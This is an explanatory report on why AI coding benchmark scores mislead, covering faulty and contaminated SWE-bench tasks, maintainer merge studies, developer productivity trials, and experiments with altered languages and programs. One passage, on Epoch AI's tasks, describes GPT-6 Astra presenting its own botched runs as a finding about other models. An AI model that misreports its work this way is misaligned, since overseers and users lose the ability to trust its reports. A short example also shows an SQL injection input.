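In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test for Pylint, a code checker, loads a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The description of one task from SymPy, an algebra library, covers only one of the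 three bugs its tests check for.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. Faulty tasks make up at least 16% of all 500, which is still more than the 5% to 10% Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on three people having approved every task, but OpenAI later found many faults that they had missed.

OpenAI also found that models' training data had included some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task, and all three could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or human fixes. Given only the label "django-11099", Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the original username pattern, the corrected one and the line numbers of the change.

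A model trained on the original fix has an advantage even when the tests are faulty. One Django task requires a setting named `edit_only`, but the issue does not mention that name. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added a setting with that name in about version 4.1. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone.

This makes very high scores hard to interpret. A model that solved every task except the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%. A model that scores 95% must also have solved at least 57 of the faulty tasks, by guessing or remembering what the tests required. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recite, so nobody can subtract the effect of memorisation. Still, the rise from 22% to 95% is far too large for faulty tests alone to explain, and newer models also do well on other software tasks.

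### SWE-bench Pro and newer benchmarks

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Pro's tasks are longer, and some come from private projects. In the first results reported by Scale Labs, GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23.1%, both using SWE-agent, while most leading models were scoring over 70% on Verified. Claude Opus 4.1 solved only 17.8% of the tasks from private code.

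The best score on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of these tasks that led the company to withdraw its recommendation. Software agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249, so OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict, which lowers scores, while others have tests that miss incomplete solutions, which raises them. A model can therefore score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken.

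Scaffolds also affect these results. In November 2026, the company Morph's comparison of coding scores listed a best result of 61.5% among models that Scale had tested with identical scaffolds. The best score reported by a developer was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5. The two lists do not cover the same models, so the scaffold may account for only part of the gap. Digital Applied reports that one model's scores varied by 5.2 points across three scaffolds.

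Other companies have built harder tests. The tasks in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) require larger changes than those in the previous version, with 89% more lines in the average reference solution. Solutions are graded on design as well as correctness, so the scores are not simply pass rates. The top models, which scored close together on the previous version, are much further apart on this one.

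| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private projects licensed from companies, so models could not have read the solutions on the public internet. The tasks include calculating taxes and moving customers from one system to another. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result in September 2026, solving 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so one or two unusual ones could change the score considerably.

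### Building a whole repository

In SWE-bench, a model makes a small change to a working project. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models could build a project from scratch. Its tasks of several sizes all came from the same 58 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++, so differences in subject matter are less likely to explain the results.

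| Task | Number of tasks | Average length in lines | Best share fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write one function | 2,324 | 29 | 71.7% |
| Write one file | 150 | 898 | 76.7% |
| Write the whole repository | 58 from a description, 58 with a skeleton | 2,464 | 31.0% |

The higher score for files than for functions does not mean that files are easier, because the researchers tested different systems on each. For whole files, they included Codex and Claude Code, coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that can run and revise their work. For functions, they compared only models and methods for choosing context. GPT-5.4 wrote 48.8% of the functions correctly when it answered directly, and 71.7% when a method called RepoCoder supplied relevant code from the project.

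The best result for whole repositories was 18 of 58 (31.0%). Many of the other repositories were close to working. Those that could be built, meaning that their parts fitted together well enough to run, usually passed most of their tests. The agents often failed at tasks that rarely arise when writing a single function, such as declaring the right libraries, configuring the build and keeping files consistent with each other.

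Giving the agents a skeleton, with the folders, file names and public functions already in place, did not consistently help and made some results worse. A skeleton removes many design decisions, but it forces the agent to fit its code to someone else's structure. The models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were not the strongest available when the study came out in October 2026, so the 31.0% probably understates what the best systems could do by then.

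## Whether code that passes its tests is usable work

SWE-bench counts a task as solved if the patch passes every test, but a project's maintainers also read the code before they merge it. METR asked maintainers to review patches that five AI models from 2024 and 2025 had written. The maintainers accepted only about 40% of the patches that had passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged. The study did not include GPT-4, so it is evidence about scoring code by tests rather than about GPT-4.

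### What tests leave out

This invented Python function looks up a customer in a shop's database:

```python
def find_customer(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

A test that looks up Maria would pass, but other names cause trouble.

| Name entered | Correct result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| `Maria` | Maria's record | Maria's record |
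| `O'Brien` | O'Brien's record | Database error |
| `' OR '1'='1` | No record | Every customer's record |

The function puts the name between quotation marks in a database query. The apostrophe in O'Brien ends the name early, which makes the query invalid. The third input also ends the name early, but then adds a condition that is always true, so an attacker could use it to read every customer's details. Tests catch these problems only if their author thought to include such inputs.

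A reviewer would probably notice the flaw, and might also object to things that no test would reveal. The project may already have a function for safe queries. The new function also has no documentation, so another programmer can't tell what it returns when two customers share a name. Duplicate code and missing documentation don't affect what the program does today, but they make it harder to change later. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) lists security flaws and poor maintainability among the known risks of AI-generated code.

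Tests can also fail to specify what the user wants. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a task from stdlib, a JavaScript library, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write `forEach`, which applies a given function to each item in a list. Its version differed from the human one in two ways that the tests did not cover.

| Behaviour | Human version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version |
|---|---|---|
| Value returned at the end | None | The list itself |
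| List-like object with items 1 and 3 but no item 2 | Calls the function three times | Calls the function twice |

The instructions don't specify either behaviour, and METR's reviewer wasn't sure which was right. A human contributor could ask the maintainers. OpenAI points out that issues and patches in open-source projects often result from long discussions, so the issue text, the merged code and the tests don't always match.

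### A full review of one model's solutions

The `forEach` task was one of 18 that METR gave to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a simple scaffold. Fifteen came from stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own programmers took an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model passed all the human-written tests in 38% of its runs (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points).

METR's researchers then read the model's solutions to 15 of the tasks, four of which had passed the tests. None was ready to merge.

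| Problem | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few new tests | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems | 7 | 2 |

One solution cut text at the right places, even when the text contained emoji made of several characters. METR judged it functionally equivalent to the human version. But the code was longer, included unnecessary checks and did not use a counting function that the library already had. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to bring it up to standard.

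The prompt may have been part of the problem. It instructed the model to test its work and run the project's formatting checks but did not mention the library's documentation, which a regular stdlib contributor would know to include. METR also notes that both projects are large and have strict standards, so the same code might be acceptable elsewhere.

### What maintainers would merge

METR's own staff had judged those solutions, but for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) hired four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

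Reviewers can be too strict or inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

Before this adjustment, the models' average acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below their average test score, and afterwards it was 24.2 points below. Together, these gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

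METR also estimated each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, under both standards.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon, tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
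| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The time horizons are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length, but the difference between the two standards is much larger than the differences between the last four models. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the bug. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was considerably worse.

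The gap between test scores and adjusted acceptance rates was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect a strict reviewer as much as worse code. Many rejections concerned details. The maintainers rated human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, even though they rejected a third of them. Even when METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' success rates were about half their test scores.

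The comparison with people was unequal. The human patches were final versions, and programmers can usually revise their work after a reviewer comments, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests and removed leftover debugging files from the AI patches. METR does not regard the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do, and expects better prompts would close some of it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

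### Whether AI saved experienced developers time

A developer can correct a flawed patch, so the time needed to reach an acceptable result is a more direct measure of usefulness. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured this in a randomised trial for METR. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, mainly using the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when AI was available. The researchers calculated:

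change in time = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the researchers corrected for difficulty because the tasks done with AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

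The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They also reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, where they needed the least help. Becker and colleagues therefore think AI could still save a lot of time in new projects or unfamiliar code, which the trial did not cover.

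METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which developers could use newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that the slowdown had probably become a speedup, but that they could not measure it reliably.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
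|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero. The estimates also probably understate how much AI helps, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

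An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, explored how much the missing tasks and developers could affect the measured speedup. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, it estimated a speedup of 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's data, but it did not present the 20% as a best guess.

Another way around the problem is to let everyone use AI and compare two models. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence of recent progress on a task with an easily measured result, but it does not show how much faster either group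 was than people without AI would have been, or whether anyone would want to maintain the code.

### Gains from imperfect code

Code that isn't ready to merge can still be worth having. In its full review, METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish a solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original programmers spent on the whole task. A user could therefore spend about 50 minutes reading the model's code before losing time by using it. But these estimates are rough, and developers in the first trial lost time when they used models of the same generation.

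Other experiments found clear gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that ran on Codex at the time, finished 55.8% faster. Becker and colleagues object that the web server was unlike most software work, that models had probably seen many similar programs in training, and that the participants could see the tests. *Echoes of AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Chatterjee and colleagues in which about 100 staff at ANZ Bank completed short Python tasks 42.3% faster with an assistant, with the largest gains among those who knew the least Python.

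*AI and jobs* (2025) describes the largest study, in which Cui and colleagues combined experiments in ordinary workplaces with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. Developers with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks per week, with larger gains for the less experienced, and the study reported no loss of quality. Becker and colleagues point out that people can complete more tasks simply by dividing their work into smaller pieces. The number of completed tasks is therefore a weaker measure than the time taken on tasks fixed in advance. But the sample is about 300 times larger than in METR's first trial and includes many people who were not experts in their project.

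Maier and colleagues combined 14 productivity studies published from 2022 to 2025. To compare different measures, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between the averages with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation. The combined effect was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). If productivity follows a normal distribution, this would put the average developer with AI at the 63rd percentile of developers without it.

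| Setting | Hedges' g | Equivalent percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.73 | 77th |
| Companies | 0.19 | 58th |
| Open-source projects | 0.01 | 50th |

Only the laboratory result differs significantly from zero. Laboratory tasks tend to be short, clearly defined and independent of existing code, much like those in HumanEval, so the gains from AI seem to shrink in the same conditions that lower benchmark scores. The evidence is limited, because there were only three company studies and four open-source ones, and their results varied widely. All of them predate the models of 2026.

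### Tests taken from real use

Benchmark designers can also start from what people ask models to do. In an early attempt, described in *My benchmark for large language models*, Carlini (2024) turned his own conversations with models into nearly 100 tests. He mostly wanted models to start a new program, change an existing one or answer a question that was hard to put into a search engine. He used plain prompts because he did not want to spend time on careful wording when he needed help.

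Most of the tests run the model's code. In one, the model has to write a C program that draws an American flag. The harness extracts the code from the reply, runs it, and shows the picture to a second model. The test passes if the second model's description mentions the United States. When Carlini connected models directly to an unfamiliar database, most failed, but GPT-4 worked out its structure and made the requested change. Models rarely managed to write programs in a language he had just invented.

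Carlini did not mind if a model had memorised an answer, since the answer would be just as useful to him. Contamination matters much less when judging usefulness than when measuring how well a model handles new problems. He warned that the benchmark reflected his own needs and did not measure general ability. The benchmark improved the choice of questions more than the grading, because a program that drew a recognisable flag would pass however badly it was written.

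Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing charts, and graded the results by hand against the requirements it sets for employees. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of these requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

A model that scores 65% may have met only the easier requirements, and so have done less than 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An employee would have to notice the mistake and repeat the experiment. Epoch had already dropped one simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and staff now partly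 automate that step.

Hong reported that all six models in the next round, in November, fell short of the employee standard. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the top two scores on Epoch's overall index. Epoch's tasks come from a single research group, so another employer might judge the work differently.

A model's results also depend on the kind of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. They chose fields where they expected AI to be most valuable. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

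## Which causes explain the fall in scores

GPT-4 solved 67% to 88% of HumanEval and 37% of ClassEval, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of SWE-bench with a scaffold. These benchmarks differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what caused the fall. Better evidence comes from experiments that change one feature of a task and keep the rest the same. In the clearest of these, GPT-4's score on a group of HumanEval tasks fell by half when researchers changed a single rule of Python. Other experiments and audits support several more causes, but none of them explains the whole fall.

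### Eight possible causes

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Longer code | Scores fall as the required code gets longer, even if it is no more intricate |
| More parts that must all be right | The model gets each part right as often as before but completes fewer whole tasks |
| Dependencies | Code that uses other methods or libraries fails more often than self-contained code of the same length |
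| Unfamiliar tasks | Scores fall when a task breaks with common habits but is no harder |
| Memorised simple tasks | Scores fall on new tasks that are just as simple |
| Unclear specifications | Scores rise when the description supplies missing details, and people fail without them too |
| Faulty tests | Scores change when researchers repair the tests and mark the same code again |
| Missing tools | Scores rise when the model can search files and run code |

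Several of these causes can apply at once, and some overlap. For example, a longer program usually has more parts, and its description can leave more out.

### One changed rule in Python

Python numbers the items in a list or text from zero, so `"qrstu"[4]` gives the fifth letter, "u". In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) invented a language, ThonPy, that is identical to Python except that it counts from one. The same expression in ThonPy gives "t". Counting from one is no harder in itself, and established languages such as MATLAB and R do it.

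The researchers told GPT-4 that ThonPy counts from one and asked it to solve HumanEval in that language, with 50 attempts per task. The change matters most on 53 of the 164 tasks, where the reference solution fails its tests under this rule. The last row of the table can be derived from the first two.

| HumanEval tasks | Python, pass@1 | ThonPy, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 164 | 87.4% | 68.2% |
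| The 53 whose reference solution fails in ThonPy | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| The other 111 | About 89.7% | About 81.4% |

GPT-4 lost about eight points even on the tasks where the reference solution works in both languages. Its solutions may have used list positions where the reference did not, or it may have adjusted code that needed no change.

GPT-4 mostly understood ThonPy's indexing rule for single expressions but often failed to apply it throughout a program. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues gave it finished programs and asked what each would print. When it reasoned step by step, it answered 90.9% of simple checks such as `"qrstu"[4]` correctly in ThonPy. On 113 harder cases where the two languages give different results, it scored 73.5% for Python and 24.8% for ThonPy.

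People might also slip back into old habits. The researchers suspect people could adapt given enough time, but did not test this. Solved examples can also help a model adapt. When GPT-4 added two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, 16 examples raised its accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%, still below the 99.9% it scored in ordinary base 10 with the same number of examples.

### Whether newer models adapt better

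In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on later models. They gave each model a program in a simplified form of C and formal rules for what every symbol does, then asked for the final values of the variables. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` subtracts and `-` adds. In another, they replaced the symbols with letters from an ancient script.

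| Model and programs | Normal symbols | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, short programs | 78% | 38% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short programs | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long programs | 69% | 49% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini did much worse with swapped meanings than with symbols it had rarely seen, so its difficulty came more from reverting to the usual meanings than from a lack of practice with the new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from 2025, had almost overcome this difficulty on short programs (median 19 lines). On machine-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, it lost 31 points with normal symbols and another 43 with swapped meanings. Unfamiliar rules and long programs therefore lower scores more together than either does alone.

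In a more extreme test, *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models 80 programming problems. The best of the models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, with the documentation in the prompt, the highest score was 11.2%, from GPT-5.4, which could revise its code after seeing the results. These languages are rare, but their inventors also made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands. A skilled programmer would struggle with these languages too, so the test can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

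### More complex code for the same job

Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for a way to make benchmark programs as complex as real ones without changing what they do. Their software, GeneBench, works like selective breeding:

1. It makes many altered copies of a program, using 22 kinds of change. For example, it can nest a loop inside another, move a calculation to a separate file, add a library call or rename a variable.
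2. It discards copies that fail the program's original tests or become too hard to read, using code from SWE-bench as the standard.
3. It picks the copies that best combine complexity with readability, and alters those again.
4. After at most an hour, it keeps the most complex of the best copies.

The final programs contained 10.7 changes on average. In one of them, the original code capitalised the last letter of a text in a single line. GeneBench moved that step to a function in another file:

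```python
def data_transformer(data, add_data):
    shuffle([71, 26, 77])
    return data + add_data.capitalize()
```

The main program now calls this function through a separate thread, which lets two pieces of code run at once. The `shuffle` line uses a machine learning library to reorder three numbers that nothing else uses.

The researchers tested 13 models on the original and rewritten programs. The tasks were predicting a program's output from its input, predicting an input from the output, translating Python into Java, and repairing a bug. In the repair tasks, both versions contained the same bug. The researchers did not test GPT-4 or ask models to write a program from a description, which is the task in HumanEval.

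The falls below are relative, so a drop from 50% to 40% counts as a 20% fall. GPT-4o is the model in the study closest to GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

| Task | Average score before | Average score after | Average fall | GPT-4o's fall | DeepSeek-R1's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the input | 56.7% | 49.6% | 14.9% | 4.4% | 6.1% |
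| Predict the output | 57.2% | 46.2% | 23.6% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Repair, HumanEval | 66.4% | 45.3% | 35.8% | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| Repair, ClassEval | 32.1% | 20.6% | 41.5% | 44.7% | 6.3% |
| Translate to Java | 43.5% | 21.7% | 60.5% | 43.7% | 18.8% |

Weak models raise the average falls because these are measured relative to the starting score. The smallest CodeLlama model's translation score fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, a drop of four percentage points but a relative fall of 83%. GPT-4o's score barely fell on three of the five tasks and fell by almost half on the other two.

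Unclear descriptions and faulty tests can't easily explain these falls, because the job and the tests stayed the same. Length is harder to rule out. Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand point out that the rewritten HumanEval programs average 458 tokens, about as long as the original ClassEval programs and far below the 8,000 or more tokens that every model could take in. But the rewritten programs were 1.7 to 6.2 times as long as the originals, which gave the models more to keep track of. Even so, the growth in length does not match the falls very well. The programs for the two prediction tasks grew the most, but scores on those tasks fell the least, while the ClassEval programs grew the least and had the second-largest fall in scores.

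No single type of change caused the fall in scores. When the researchers made just one change per program, the models gave almost the same answers as before. The programs on which a model went from success to failure had more changes than average (12.8).

Unfamiliarity may explain some of the fall. Models have probably seen HumanEval's programs many times, and rewriting the programs makes them harder to recognise. Real programmers also have little reason to shuffle numbers that nobody uses, so some of the added code is distracting rather than realistic. After the researchers trained two small models on 106,000 rewritten programs, the models' average fall shrank from about 42% to 17%. However, the training set included other rewrites of the test programs, so the models may have learned those programs as well as the style. When the prompt included a rewritten example, the average fall across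 all 13 models grew from 35.2% to 41.0%.

### What made real functions hard for GPT-4

In *CODEBENCHGEN*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 itself. They used a language model to turn 1,931 functions from 367 GitHub projects into tasks that run on their own. Each prompt contains a description and the surrounding code, and the model being tested writes one function. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 solved 37.2% of the tasks at the first attempt, the highest share among the 12 models tested.

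The researchers grouped the tasks by several features and compared GPT-4's scores between groups. They also ran a regression on all these features together, using the results of ten models including GPT-4.

| Feature of the task | GPT-4's score | Effect in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Longer function to write | Lower | Lower scores, one of the two strongest effects |
| More function calls | Lower | No significant effect |
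| More libraries | Lower, especially with external libraries | Lower scores |
| More surrounding code | Slightly higher | Higher scores |

Functions with more calls also tend to be longer, which probably explains why the effect of calls disappeared in the regression. The amount of code the models had to write affected their scores, but longer prompts did not lower them at these lengths (at most 1,529 tokens for the context and solution together), perhaps because they gave the models more information.

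These comparisons are still between different functions, so a long function may be hard because it does something complicated or because its description omits more. The project a function came from had as strong an effect as its length, so the measured features leave out much of what makes a task hard.

### GPT-4 against people

Xie and colleagues also gave 64 of the tasks to computer science graduate students. The students could search the web but not use AI. After each attempt, they and GPT-4 saw the test results and could revise their code.

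| Number of revisions | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.6% | 34.4% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| 2 | 51.6% | 57.8% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 60.9% |
| 4 | 57.8% | 68.8% |
| 5 to 17 | Not tested | 81.3% |

GPT-4's lead at the first attempt was only four tasks, so it may be due to chance. The students' low first score is more informative, because if two thirds of first attempts by trained people fail, a model's low first score is weak evidence that it can't program.

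A student's first attempts at one task failed because the description left out a requirement, while GPT-4 failed because it did not use information it had. The task was to produce a list reporting a model's accuracy, and the tests required the label "acc", which the description never mentioned. The student learned this from an error message and passed on the third attempt. GPT-4 wrote a function that needed two inputs, although the prompt showed that it had to work with none. The error message identified the problem, but GPT-4 submitted the same code twice more, and its fourth version had the same fault.

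The tests may also have favoured GPT-4, which generated the first set. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 6.6 percentage points on its own tests but by only 3.0 on tests that GPT-3.5 generated. Adding the GPT-3.5 tests lowered GPT-4's overall score from 42.5% to 37.2% but did not change the ranking of the four models compared.

### How well each explanation holds up

| Explanation | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
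| Longer code | Supported as a pattern, untested as a separate cause | Scores fell with function length in CodeBenchGen, but no experiment changed only the length |
| More parts that must all be right | Supported | Each extra instruction cut Codex's success by a factor of two to three |
| Dependencies | Partly supported | ClassEval methods that call other methods failed more often, but the number of calls had no separate effect in CodeBenchGen |
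| Unfamiliar tasks | Supported | GPT-4's score halved on the HumanEval tasks most affected by ThonPy's rule |
| Memorised simple tasks | Supported for contest problems, largely refuted for HumanEval | GPT-4 failed most newer Codeforces problems, but commercial models did about as well on other new, easy problems as on HumanEval+ |
| Unclear specifications | Supported | Newer models wrote many more correct classes when they could see some tests first |
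| Faulty tests | Supported, but too small to explain the whole fall | Repairing ClassEval's tests and descriptions raised newer models' scores by about 8 points |
| Missing tools | Supported for whole projects | SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's SWE-bench score from 1.31% to 12.47% |

Each cause matters more on some benchmarks than on others. Tools mattered a great deal on SWE-bench, where the model had to find the right file, but running the code and repairing crashes barely helped GPT-4 on BigCodeBench.

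Faulty tests also widened the gap between the scores. HumanEval's tests were too lenient, which made GPT-4's score on simple tasks too high, while some tests for realistic tasks rejected correct code.

Of the possible causes, dependencies most need a cleaner experiment. *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (2024) comes close. It pairs each original problem with a second one that the model must solve using its own solution to the first. But the second problem is also harder by design, so a lower score could come from the extra difficulty as well as the dependency. A cleaner experiment would set the same second problem twice, once with a correct solution to the first problem supplied and once without.

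Nobody can yet say what percentage of GPT-4's fall came from each cause. The experiments used different models and tasks, and the effects cannot be added together because the causes overlap.

### Levels, rankings and trends

GPT-4's scores on simple tasks did not predict how high it would score on realistic ones. No fixed correction would solve this, because the size of the fall differs so much between models. On the HumanEval repair tasks, WizardCoder-33B's score fell from 63.4% to 21.3% after GeneBench rewrote the programs, while CodeLlama-34B's fell from 58.5% to 50.0%.

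Simple scores predicted rankings well when the models were far apart. Wu and colleagues tested four models on HumanEval, and their order was the same in Python and ThonPy: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The 13 models in the GeneBench study allow a comparison with real bugs, because the researchers also tested them on 94 tasks from SWE-bench that needed only small changes. The models received the right files and used a scaffold called Agentless. A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. Calculated from the published scores, the correlations with the original HumanEval repair scores are:

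| Compared with | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten HumanEval repair | All 13 | 0.86 |
| SWE-bench bugs | All 13 | 0.41 |
| SWE-bench bugs | The ten weaker models | −0.31 |

The three strongest models, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, ranked first, second and third on both the simple repairs and the real bugs. Among the other ten, scores on the simple repairs did not predict scores on the real bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-33B repaired 79.9% of the simple HumanEval programs and 10 of the 94 real bugs, while the smallest CodeLlama model repaired only 25.0% of the programs but 12 of the bugs. Two of the ten produced no valid patches, probably because they could take in too little text. Among the remaining eight, the correlation between the two scores is −0.14, which is no evidence of any relation with so few models.

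The same data undermine the study's conclusion that rewritten benchmarks can stand in for real ones. GPT-4o repaired 21.0% of the rewritten ClassEval programs but 47.9% of the real bugs. Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand base their argument on the averages across models, which were close, at 20.6% for the rewritten programs and 17.6% for the real bugs.

Scores on simple tasks predicted that models would improve on realistic tasks, but not how quickly. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on both HumanEval and ClassEval, and later models kept improving on both short and realistic tasks. But GPT-4 had already reached 88.4% on HumanEval in one test, so later models could gain at most 11.6 points there. On SWE-bench Verified, the best reported score in June 2026 was more than 70 points above GPT-4 Turbo's.

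## What a capability claim should report

Two papers about GPT-4 drew wide attention in 2023 with headline figures that did not give readers enough information to see how the results had come about. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that the share of GPT-4's programs that LeetCode accepted had fallen from 52% to 10% in three months. The drop came mostly from formatting marks around the code. *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 had answered every question in a test based on MIT's courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. That result came from a procedure that let GPT-4 try again after a wrong answer.

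### Eight facts to give with a score

| Fact to report | A GPT-4 result that shows why |
|---|---|
| Model version | LeetCode accepted 52% of programs from the March 2023 version and 10% from the June version |
| Harness, including how it extracts the answer | The same version scored 67.1% or 85.4% on HumanEval, depending on the prompt and the parser |
| Number of attempts | The perfect MIT score allowed up to 15 attempts per question |
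| Reference group | The bar exam score fell from about the 90th percentile to the 62nd when the comparison was with first-time candidates |
| Contamination check | GPT-4 solved 81.4% of older easy Codeforces problems and 11.7% of newer ones |
| Test quality | Stricter tests lowered a HumanEval score from 88.4% to 76.2% |
| Uncertainty | GPT-4 solved three of 45 hard LeetCode problems, too few for a precise score |
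| Range of tasks | With one scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo repaired 87.7% of short programs but solved 12.47% of SWE-bench |

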